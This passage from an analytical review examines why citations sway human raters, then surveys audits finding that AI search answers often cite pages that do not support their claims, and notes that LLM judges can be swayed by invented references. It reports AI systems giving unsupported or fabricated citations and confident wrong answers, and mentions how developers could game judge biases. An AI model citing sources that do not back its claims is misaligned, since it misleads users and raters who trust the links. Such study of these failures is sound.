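When a citation raises the approval of raters who never open the link, they must be responding to something visible in the answer itself. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations, which differ on when a bad citation should stop persuading raters, for example when they have more at stake or know more about the subject.

### A shortcut for quality

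*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people judge the arguments on their merits. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are. People tend to take the central route when they care about the topic and are able to judge it, and cues matter more when they care less or are less able to judge. A rater who has no personal stake in the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc and has forgotten most of their school physics might well treat three links as the sign of a good answer.

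The same two psychologists tested the effect of the number of arguments in 1984. Participants read strong or weak arguments for a new graduation exam that would start either the next year or in ten years, according to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that some participants read nine arguments and others three. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected people's attitudes but the quality did not. When it was a year away, quality mattered instead, and extra weak arguments made the message less persuasive. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn a rule that "length implies strength", because the strong messages they have seen were usually longer.

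If citations work like arguments, irrelevant ones should win votes from casual raters and lose votes from raters who care about the subject and know it well. The votes on Search Arena and SciArena follow this pattern, although the two sites differ in many other ways. Raters may also use the identity of the source as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that a source's expertise influenced people most when the issue didn't affect them personally, while argument quality influenced them most when it did.

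The evidence on numbers of arguments is mixed, however. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments persuaded people more than two when they expected to discuss the topic later. These people had a reason to think carefully, and six good arguments make a better case than two, so a preference for more arguments isn't always a shortcut. A 1987 study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments with three and found no significant main effect.

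Researchers have also had trouble reproducing a related prediction, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, summarises an attempt with 2,365 participants. Participants found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but the gap didn't reliably depend on how much they enjoyed thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* describes a later attempt, with an improved procedure and 1,219 people at nine sites, that did find the predicted difference, though it was much smaller than previously reported. Both attempts concerned a personality trait, so they are weak evidence about whether higher stakes would make raters more careful.

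Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed through cues to fade sooner and yield more easily to counterarguments. This would help readers but would not affect training, because raters vote within minutes of reading an answer.

### Endorsement by others

The two-route theory describes when readers rely on a cue, but not why a link would make an answer more convincing. Ding and colleagues suggest that links work through social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for people's tendency to do what they see others doing. A citation suggests that someone other than the chatbot supports the answer.

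On this account, five citations should raise trust more than one, because each adds an endorsement. Ding and colleagues expected this but didn't find it, and they suggest that additional citations bring diminishing returns. However, their data don't rule out a fairly large benefit. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the margin of error on the difference between one citation and five is about 0.4 points either way, so the extra four could have added as much trust as the first.

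The experiment was also a poor test of endorsement, because participants saw only bracketed numbers unless they hovered over them. Those who didn't hover couldn't tell who the endorsers were, or even whether the five links led to five different organisations. Researchers' votes on SciArena and ResearchQA are more informative. The researchers favoured answers with more diverse sources, but not answers that cited the same sources more often, which makes sense if readers are counting endorsers.

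Social proof is a loose explanation, however, which makes it hard to refute. Ding and colleagues also use it to explain why participants rated answers to political questions higher. There they treat the chatbot's own reply as the endorsement, because people often phrased these questions in line with their existing views. But if a chatbot's reply can be an endorsement, answers without citations also have social proof.

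### The option of checking

A citation may also reassure readers because they could check it, even if they never do. Ding and colleagues connect this idea to an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which they attribute to the philosopher Annette Baier. In this account, trusting a mechanic means letting them repair the car without supervision.

Baier's own first definition of trust, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), is somewhat different: "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Parents who trust a babysitter give that person the opportunity to do harm and are confident that they won't take it. Baier distinguishes this from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Most people's attitude to a chatbot is probably closer to reliance, unless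 they think it has good or ill will towards them.

In *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, Gordon (2022) reviews several versions of the claim that monitoring undermines trust. He traces one to Baier's remark that trust is a "fragile plant" which may not survive an inspection of its roots. But Baier was asking whether people should examine their reasons for trusting each other, which is different from watching what the other person does. Gordon argues that monitoring can also help build trust. After an affair, for instance, a promise from the unfaithful partner is worth little, but evidence that the affair has ended may allow trust to recover.

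Gordon discusses a parent who watches a babysitter through a video feed, which suggests that the parent doesn't trust the babysitter. An unread citation is more like a camera whose feed the parent never watches. The parent still learns something if the babysitter readily agrees to the camera, because someone who planned to neglect the child would probably object. Similarly, readers may assume that a writer with something to hide wouldn't tell them where to check.

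Inferring from an unread citation that a claim is supported is sound only if the writer would face consequences for a bad citation. A person who cites a page that doesn't support their claim risks embarrassment, but a language model may add a link simply because training has made links likely after claims of that kind.

If citations reassure people because they could check them, one link should reassure almost as much as five. A link that readers know they can't open, such as one to a confidential report, should reassure them much less. Ding and colleagues didn't vary whether people could open the sources, so their experiment can't test the second prediction.

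### Photographs and "truthiness"

Citations could also make a claim feel true even if readers conclude nothing about its source. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) studied how people's beliefs shift when a claim appears with related material that isn't evidence for it, in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*.

In the first experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, half of them with a photo of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for each name and others judged "This famous person is dead", with three seconds to answer. Photos made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim, mainly when the name was unfamiliar, even though a photo of a politician at a podium doesn't show whether the politician is still alive. The same thing happened with 48 students in Canada.

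Newman and colleagues then tested whether words could have the same effect as photos. They gave half of another 54 students short descriptions instead of photos, listing details such as the person's sex, hair and occupation, and the descriptions worked about as well. In the last experiment, 70 students judged trivia claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". They were more likely to call a difficult claim true if it came with a related photo, such as one of macadamia nuts for this claim.

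A photo or description may help people think of things that seem to fit the claim. One person in a later pilot test accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because "they kind of look like peaches". People may also take it as a sign that the claim is true when related ideas come to mind easily. Newman and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The experiment with descriptions is the most relevant to citations because a source's title, like a description, is a few related words. A link labelled "Boiling water at altitude" could help someone picture a pan of water on a mountain, regardless of the figure on the page.

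*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), by mostly the same team, compared related photos with unrelated ones, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers. The table shows how far photos shifted people towards answering "true", compared with no photo. A shift of 0.16 would raise the share of "true" answers from 50% to about 56%.

| What each person saw | Participants in each experiment | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
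|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photo | 208, 204 and 216 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Claims with and without photos, the photos being all related or all unrelated | 196 and 185 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Only one kind of claim throughout | 301 and 301 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Neither shift in the last row is significant. Newman and colleagues think the effect disappears because people notice only that a claim is easy to process when other claims are harder. In another experiment, 65 students rated false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). The average rating was 5.25 with a related photo, 5.11 with an unrelated one and 5.06 with none.

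The effect seems fairly robust when people see claims both with and without photos. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) notes that it has replicated several times, and The Jury Expert's *The truthiness of visual evidence* (2013) reports that it lasted up to two days. The 2012 paper cited a related finding that brain images made neuroscience articles more convincing, but a large replication found little or no evidence of this.

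Truthiness can't easily explain why citations raised trust in Ding's experiment. Each participant saw the same number of citations in every answer, so no participant could compare cited answers with uncited ones, and a bracketed number gives people nothing to picture. Truthiness could have a stronger effect when raters vote between two answers, since they may see one with many source titles beside one with few. There, links with obviously unrelated titles should have no effect or even lose the answer votes.

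### When a citation is evidence

All of this can make readers sound gullible, but relying on a citation without opening it is often reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes and argue that people use cues and arguments in the same basic way, as evidence for a conclusion. If a citation is evidence, Bayes' rule gives its strength:

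odds after seeing the citation = odds before × P(cited | true) / P(cited | false)

Here P(cited | true) is the share of true claims that have a citation, and P(cited | false) is the share of false claims that have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors cite a source for 80% of their true claims but only 20% of their false ones, because false citations get them into trouble. A reader who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false starts with odds of 1 to 1. The citation multiplies these by 0.8/0.2, giving odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the claim is true, even if the reader never opens the source. A missing citation lowers the chance to 20%.

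Now suppose that a language model cites a source for 90% of its claims, whether they are true or false. The ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so a citation leaves the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 1. A reader who learned to trust citations by reading careful human authors will still be 80% confident in claims that are true only half the time.

Real models probably fall between these cases. If half of a model's claims are true, and it cites 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, a citation raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 60%. That is much weaker evidence than the reader assumes.

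The difference between the two settings comes from what happens to people who cite falsely. Suppose an author gains one unit of credibility from a bad citation that nobody exposes, and loses 50 if somebody does. Citing falsely then benefits the author on average only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. On a widely read page, such as a Wikipedia article, a few careful readers can keep the risk above that level. A chatbot's answer rarely gets such scrutiny, and a bad citation has no consequences for the model unless a complaint affects its training.

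Relying on other people's checks also saves a lot of time. Petty and Cacioppo quote an earlier argument that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message, because people who did so would have little attention left for anything else.

Bayes' rule can also explain why readers might not care about extra citations. If each of five citations were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, together they would give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if authors who cite anything always cite five sources, the other four citations add no evidence, and the odds are still only 4 to 1. A reader who sees citations mainly as a sign of a careful author gets most of that evidence from the first one.

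### Testing the explanations

Three results from the experiments and votes help compare the explanations. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Bad links probably worked about as well as good ones for people who didn't look at them. ResearchQA's annotators penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list.

| Explanation | Five citations instead of one | Unopened link to a page that doesn't support the claim | Visible mismatch |
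|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for quality | More trust | No loss | Loss, if the reader is careful |
| Endorsement | More trust, if the sources differ | No loss | Loss |
| Option of checking | Little change | No loss | Loss |
| Truthiness | More trust, if the titles add detail | No loss, if the title is on topic | Little change |
| Citation as evidence | Depends on how independent they are | No loss | Loss |

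The result for unopened links is the most worrying for training, but all the explanations predict it, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The penalty for mismatched citations counts mainly against the truthiness explanation, since a number with no entry in the reference list doesn't make a claim harder to picture. The penalty also fits the idea that careful readers look past cues, because nearly all the annotators were PhD students. But the study had no casual raters, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the mismatches too.

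The comparison of one citation with five favours the explanation that citations persuade because readers could check them, or that readers treat them as a package. This evidence is weak because the margin of error is wide, and votes on Search Arena point the other way. More than one explanation could also be true. A rater in a hurry might rely on citations out of a habit formed when citations were good evidence.

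New experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could make the links impossible to open, which should affect approval most if people value the option of checking. They could attribute five citations to either one organisation or five, which should affect approval most if people count endorsements. To test the two-route theory, they could ask some participants to act on the answer, for example by choosing a medicine for themselves, and see whether irrelevant links persuade those participants less.

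The most useful experiment for developers would be to tell some raters that the system cites sources for 90% of its claims, whether the claims are true or false. Raters who treat citations as evidence should then stop rewarding them, and a one-sentence warning in the instructions might be enough to improve the votes. If raters believed the warning but still preferred answers with links, the preference would be a habit that information alone doesn't correct, and developers would have to change the rating task, for example by showing the relevant source passage next to each claim.

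## Audits of whether AI search citations support the claims

Several teams have opened the links in AI answers to see whether the pages support the claims. Their headline failure rates range from 11% to more than 60%, mostly because they counted different things.

### Four search engines in 2023

Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four generative search engines. The queries included old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, and questions people had just posted on Reddit. The team hired 34 annotators, who spent about four minutes on each answer that had citations. The team had three annotators judge each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time.

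On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations helped to support their sentence. Annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative. The last column of the table shows how closely sentences copied the wording of the pages that supported them.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness | Similarity to source wording |
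|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Bing Chat had the highest citation precision and the lowest usefulness rating, and YouChat had the reverse. The correlation between the two measures is −0.96. Liu and colleagues conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations, but the correlation uses only four engines' averages, so it doesn't show that people preferred the badly cited answers from any one engine. The correlation between citation recall and usefulness is about −0.5, which means very little with four points.

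Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. A page almost certainly supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. Bing Chat also had the lowest fluency rating, 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.59 for YouChat.

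This explains Bing Chat's results well, but it doesn't fit the other engines as well. Perplexity copied the least and still had the second-highest precision. YouChat copied nearly as much as NeevaAI, but its precision was eight points lower.

The ratings are relevant to training on approval because annotators gave them before judging any citations, much like a rater who doesn't check. They gave the highest score to YouChat, whose citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. YouChat often gave no citation at all, so its high score is hardly evidence that citations raise approval, but it does show that people can find answers very useful when the support for them is poor.

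Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 58.5% on old Google queries that a Wikipedia passage could answer and 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the engine writes unsupported sentences when its search finds no page that answers the question directly.

### Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026

In the largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered trending US searches into Google 55,393 times over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of these, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

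A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into single facts, such as "The 2026 NFL Draft is a three-day event", which produced 98,020 checkable claims. It compared each claim with the text of every page cited anywhere in the overview and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
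| Vague | A page supports it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, a page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted, and for 7.0%, the text the researchers had retrieved didn't address it. For example, one overview included the claim that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

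They tested both of the model's jobs against human judgement. To check how well it extracted claims, two annotators read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims the model had taken from them. Only 24 claims were faulty, mostly because they were unclear out of context or described a source instead of a fact. But the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six, and nobody knows how well the sources supported those.

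For the second job, the annotators relabelled 100 claims, 20 from each category. They agreed with the model on 98, including all 60 that it had labelled ambiguous, incorrect or omitted, so the model was nearly always right when it called a claim unsupported. Its accuracy was 95.6% when weighted by how common each label is.

The test is weaker at detecting unsupported claims that the model labelled as supported. In both of its errors, the model rated the support too highly, once with a "clear" label and once with a "vague" one. Since 84.6% of all claims were labelled "clear", an error rate of one in 20 for that label would affect about 4% of all claims. With a sample this small, the true error rate for that label could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. Some of those errors would not change the share of unsupported claims, because a claim that should have been labelled "vague" still counts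 as supported, but the real share could be well above 11%.

The "vague" label is generous. One example in the model's instructions is a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera, with a source that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". That source wouldn't pass the "according to" test, because a reader couldn't learn anything about the camera from it. If all the vague claims counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15.4%.

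Other problems with the method inflate the unsupported rate. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media or YouTube, so a claim that came from a video would usually have been labelled omitted. The rate would fall to 5.3% if every claim labelled incorrect or omitted in an overview that cited such a site was actually supported there. The researchers also collected the cited pages hours or days after the overviews, when weather pages had already changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, were labelled supported.

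The abstract describes source quality and claim support as "largely independent", meaning that better sources alone wouldn't fix the unsupported claims. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient for the two, and its averages by subject suggest that they may be related. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of cited sites from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines existing ratings of news sites. The five subjects with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. Technology and shopping do poorly on both. These averages don't show whether an individual claim is more likely to be supported when its source is credible.

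Citing a credible source also doesn't prevent a bad summary. The model can add a detail that a good newspaper never printed, as it could with any other page.

### Medical questions in autumn 2026

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result from the same Google product. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers dropped a few overviews with almost no text, which left 3,474 overviews containing 24,060 statements. They counted each paragraph or bullet point, together with its citations, as one statement.

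They could score only about half of the statements.

| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited but not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| Undecided because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |

The first two rows contain 12,175 statements, 47.1% of which had support. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the pages cited for it.

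The scores came from HallOumi, an open classifier built to compare statements with source documents. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found it too strict. Of the 67 statements that people judged supported, HallOumi agreed on 51, a sensitivity of 76.1%. Of the 33 that people judged unsupported, it agreed on 30, a specificity of 90.9%. A standard formula from medical screening uses these two numbers to correct the observed rate:

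corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%, as the corrected share of cited statements that were supported. The confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 hand-checked statements. Even at the upper end, nearly a third of the cited statements lacked support.

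The treatment of unreadable pages probably makes the overviews look better than they were. A statement that cited an unreadable page could still count as supported if another cited page supported it. If the readable pages didn't support it, however, the researchers set it aside as undecided instead of counting it as unsupported. The uncorrected rate of support would have been 39% if every undecided statement had been unsupported, and 56% if every one had been supported.

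Agnoli and colleagues then tested whether overviews with better-supported statements gave better medical information. GPT-4.1 marked each overview against the physicians' criteria, and the average overview earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements. The 320 overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

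A strong relationship is unlikely, even allowing for random error in the measures, which pulls a correlation towards zero. There was a lot of error here because each overview had only about four scorable statements and the classifier makes mistakes. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, the true correlation would be about twice the observed one. For accuracy and completeness combined, the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.05, which would double to only 0.10.

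A bigger limitation is that the accuracy score mostly reflects omissions. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted and 11% were for including something wrong. Checking a statement against its source can't reveal what the answer left out, so a short overview could have perfect citations and still lose most of its points. The result therefore doesn't show whether supported medical claims are more likely to be true than unsupported ones. To test that, physicians would have to judge the individual statements that HallOumi scored.

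Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the sources may be out of date, that the model may rely on its parameters more than on the pages, or that it may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. They can't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, the presence of citations did not indicate how well an overview met the physicians' standards. The physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim.

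### Finding and reporting the news

Two large tests by news organisations in 2025 measured different things. The first, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), tested whether AI search tools could find the source of a passage. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took extracts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave each extract to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They had chosen extracts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

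The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 requests incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 extracts. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times.

These failures concern whether the link works and leads to the right article. The tools made no claim about the world that the article could support or contradict. The task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Some publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, so a tool might not have had access to the article, in which case it should have said that it couldn't find the source. Microsoft's Copilot did this more often than it answered, but the other tools were all more likely to give a wrong answer than to do so.

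In the second test, journalists judged ordinary answers about current affairs. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and evaluated 2,709 answers. For sourcing, they judged whether the source the assistant provided supported the claims in the answer.

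Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy, at 20%. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. Without Gemini, the average would have been 18% instead of 31%.

When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a quotation to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The programme was satirical, so even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source.

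The 31% includes answers with no sources and answers with sourcing claims that nobody could verify, so it isn't the share of answers whose links failed to support them. The prompts may also have caused some of the sourcing problems. Each began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which could lead the assistant to name that broadcaster even when the information came from somewhere else.

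### Cited pages written by AI

A citation can support its claim and still be poor evidence if a language model wrote the cited page. *Synthetic Sources*, which supplied the earlier figure of nine citations per answer, checked for AI-written pages among those cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

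The true share is probably higher, since Pangram seems to miss a good deal of AI writing. It flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it also failed to flag 31.4% of 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the correction formula above would raise 16% to about 23%. This estimate is rough because the researchers assumed that all 105 articles were AI-written, and the cited pages may be easier or harder to classify.

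Copilot had the highest share of AI-written sources, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. According to the paper's description, these are shares of all the pages each engine cited, including pages the researchers couldn't read, so they are too low to compare directly with the overall 16%.

None of this shows that the AI-written pages were wrong or failed to support the claims. An AI-written page about vitamin supplements may be a fair summary of good research. But a reader may count two links as independent sources when similar models trained on similar text could have written both pages. If both pages repeat the same mistake, checking the links will make the reader more confident in it.

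### Comparing the percentages

The audits counted different units and used different definitions of failure.

| Audit | What it counted | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | The pages cited for the sentence don't fully support it, or it has no citation | 48.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations | The citation doesn't help to support its sentence | 25.5% |
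| Xu and colleagues | Single facts | No page cited anywhere in the answer supports it, or the pages conflict | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Paragraphs and bullet points with citations | The pages cited for it support less than half of its factual sentences | 52.9% (43.3% corrected) |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Requests to identify an article | Incorrect details of the source | Over 60% |
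| EBU | Whole answers | A journalist saw a serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | Cited pages with readable text | A detector classified the page as AI-written | 16% |

An imaginary answer shows how much the definitions matter. It has five bullet points, each a single sentence containing two facts, and the cited pages contain nine of the ten facts. One bullet point has no citation, another cites the wrong page although its facts are on a page cited elsewhere in the answer, and a third includes the one fact missing from the cited pages.

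Under Xu's method, one fact in ten is unsupported, a failure rate of 10%. Under Liu's method, three of the five sentences fail (60%) because of the missing citation, the wrong page and the missing fact. Agnoli's method excludes the uncited bullet point, and two of the remaining four fail (50%). A journalist in the EBU study would give the whole answer one rating. The answer is the same in each case, so ranking these percentages would only show how the methods differ.

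The large gap between the two audits of AI Overviews is probably due partly to the pages they checked. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the overview. The subject matter doesn't seem to explain the gap, since 94.8% of the health claims in Xu's audit passed, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews triggered by trending searches. HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words and often describe a complicated case. Agnoli and colleagues mention that an earlier evaluation with the same classifier, featured in the New York Times, found support for 67% of statements in AI Overviews on non-medical subjects. That is closer to their result than to Xu's, so the choice of classifier probably matters as well.

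The two studies treated unreadable pages differently, which makes the gap between their failure rates look smaller. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if its only support was on a page they hadn't collected, which raised their failure rate. Agnoli and colleagues excluded such claims, which may well have lowered theirs.

An audit can also report a much higher failure rate if it counts whole answers instead of claims. In Xu's audit, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported, but 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues cite a failure rate of between 50% and 90% from SourceCheckup, a 2025 automated check of medical references. They describe this as a share of statements, but SourceCheckup counted whole responses, which failed if any part lacked support. It is therefore fairer to compare that range with 58.1% than with 11.0%, which makes the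 two results much closer.

The difference between the failure rates per claim and per report is even greater for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. If a report makes 200 claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The same search can also give different results on different days. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on how websites get cited by AI systems, describes a study in which only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. When a search reappeared in Xu and colleagues' data on another day, the average overlap was 0.157, measured as the number of shared pages divided by the number of different pages in the two lists. For two lists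 of eight pages, that is about two pages in common. This variation averages out over thousands of answers, but a single run of 200 extracts, as in the Tow Center's test, is weak evidence of small differences between tools.

The share of citations that fail to support their claims is the most relevant number for the argument about training. Only Liu and colleagues measured it directly, and their figure of 25.5% is from 2023. Agnoli's 43.3% is the closest recent equivalent, but it comes from hard medical questions.

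### Change since 2023

Differences in method explain part of the gap between Liu's 51.5% and Xu's 89.0% three years later. One difference is the choice of engines. YouChat gave so few citations that dropping it from Liu's sample raises average recall to 65.0%. Xu's rules were also more lenient, since any page in the overview could support a claim and a vague match was enough, and this must account for some of the remaining gap. Splitting sentences into single facts also raises Xu's figure. If each fact has an 89% chance of support and a sentence contains two independent facts, both will have support only 79% of the time.

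A stricter comparison doesn't show an improvement. A rough equivalent of Liu's recall can be calculated from Agnoli's data by counting uncited factual statements as failures and leaving out undecided ones. By this measure, about 6,900 of 17,171 statements (40%) have support. The closest match in Liu's audit may be the Oxford essay questions, which were also difficult and had a recall of 44.3%. The audits differ in their questions, engines and unit of counting, so the lower figure doesn't show that citations have got worse.

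The best evidence of progress comes from the BBC, which evaluated the same four assistants twice. Its first study, published in February 2025, found serious problems in 51% of answers. In the BBC's part of the EBU study a few months later, the figure was 37%. Both figures cover every type of problem, including inaccuracy and missing context, so sourcing may have improved by more or less than 14 points. The researchers also revised the method between the two rounds and used the free versions of the assistants in the second.

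Broken links may have become less of a problem, at least in Google's overviews. Xu and colleagues got text from more than 99% of the cited pages they tried to collect, whereas most of Grok 3's links in the Tow Center's test led to error pages. The two studies tested different products on different tasks, but it makes sense that a system that cites pages it has just retrieved would rarely invent a URL.

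Repeating Liu's audit on current engines would give a much clearer answer at little cost. Liu and colleagues paid annotators $1.00 for each answer with citations, so judging 1,450 answers at the same rate would cost at most $1,450 per engine. The new annotators would need the original instructions, and they should also judge a sample of the 2023 answers to check whether they are stricter or more lenient than the first group.

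## How automated judges respond to citations

LLM judges and reward models often replace human raters, but they usually don't have access to the cited pages. Hou and colleagues, for example, gave the four judges they tested only the answers.

If a reward model scores answers higher for having citations, whether or not the citations support the claims, it will reward unsupportive citations more consistently than a mixed group of raters would. If it scores answers lower for having citations, training could discourage good sourcing. Researchers have found both scoring patterns.

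### Invented citations in pairs of answers

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared how human and LLM judges reacted to answers with fake references. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as showing that fabricated citations can disrupt LLM judges' accuracy, and reports a similar test on six models.

Ye and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 Turbo invent a citation for one answer in each pair. The citation was a book, a quotation from a famous person or a web address. Each judge compared the original pair twice and the altered pair once. The repeat matters because the judges answered with some randomness and sometimes changed their verdict even when the pair was the same.

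| Judge | Same verdict on the unchanged pair | Same verdict after adding a citation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The citations clearly affected ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2. The gaps for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could easily be due to chance, especially because the figures for unchanged pairs seem to come from a larger set of 439. Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for every judge, which is mildly reassuring because generative search engines cite web pages.

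These figures don't show which way the verdicts moved, because a judge that switched to the answer with the citation would get the same score as one that switched away from it. Ye and colleagues describe one case in which ChatGPT switched towards the citation. The question was whether extreme poverty had increased, and ChatGPT at first chose the answer that explained why people get this wrong. It switched to the other answer after the researchers added an invented web address to it.

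Ye and colleagues write that ChatGPT used the fake reference to justify switching its verdict. But its explanation praised the World Bank statistics, which were in the answer before the reference was added, and didn't mention the web address. ChatGPT also changed its verdict on about one in ten unchanged pairs, so this switch may have had nothing to do with the citation.

### References that lowered the score

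Chen's paper reported that judges treat references as a sign of quality even when they are irrelevant. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured the direction of this effect to see whether a developer could exploit it to raise a model's score. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed rival.

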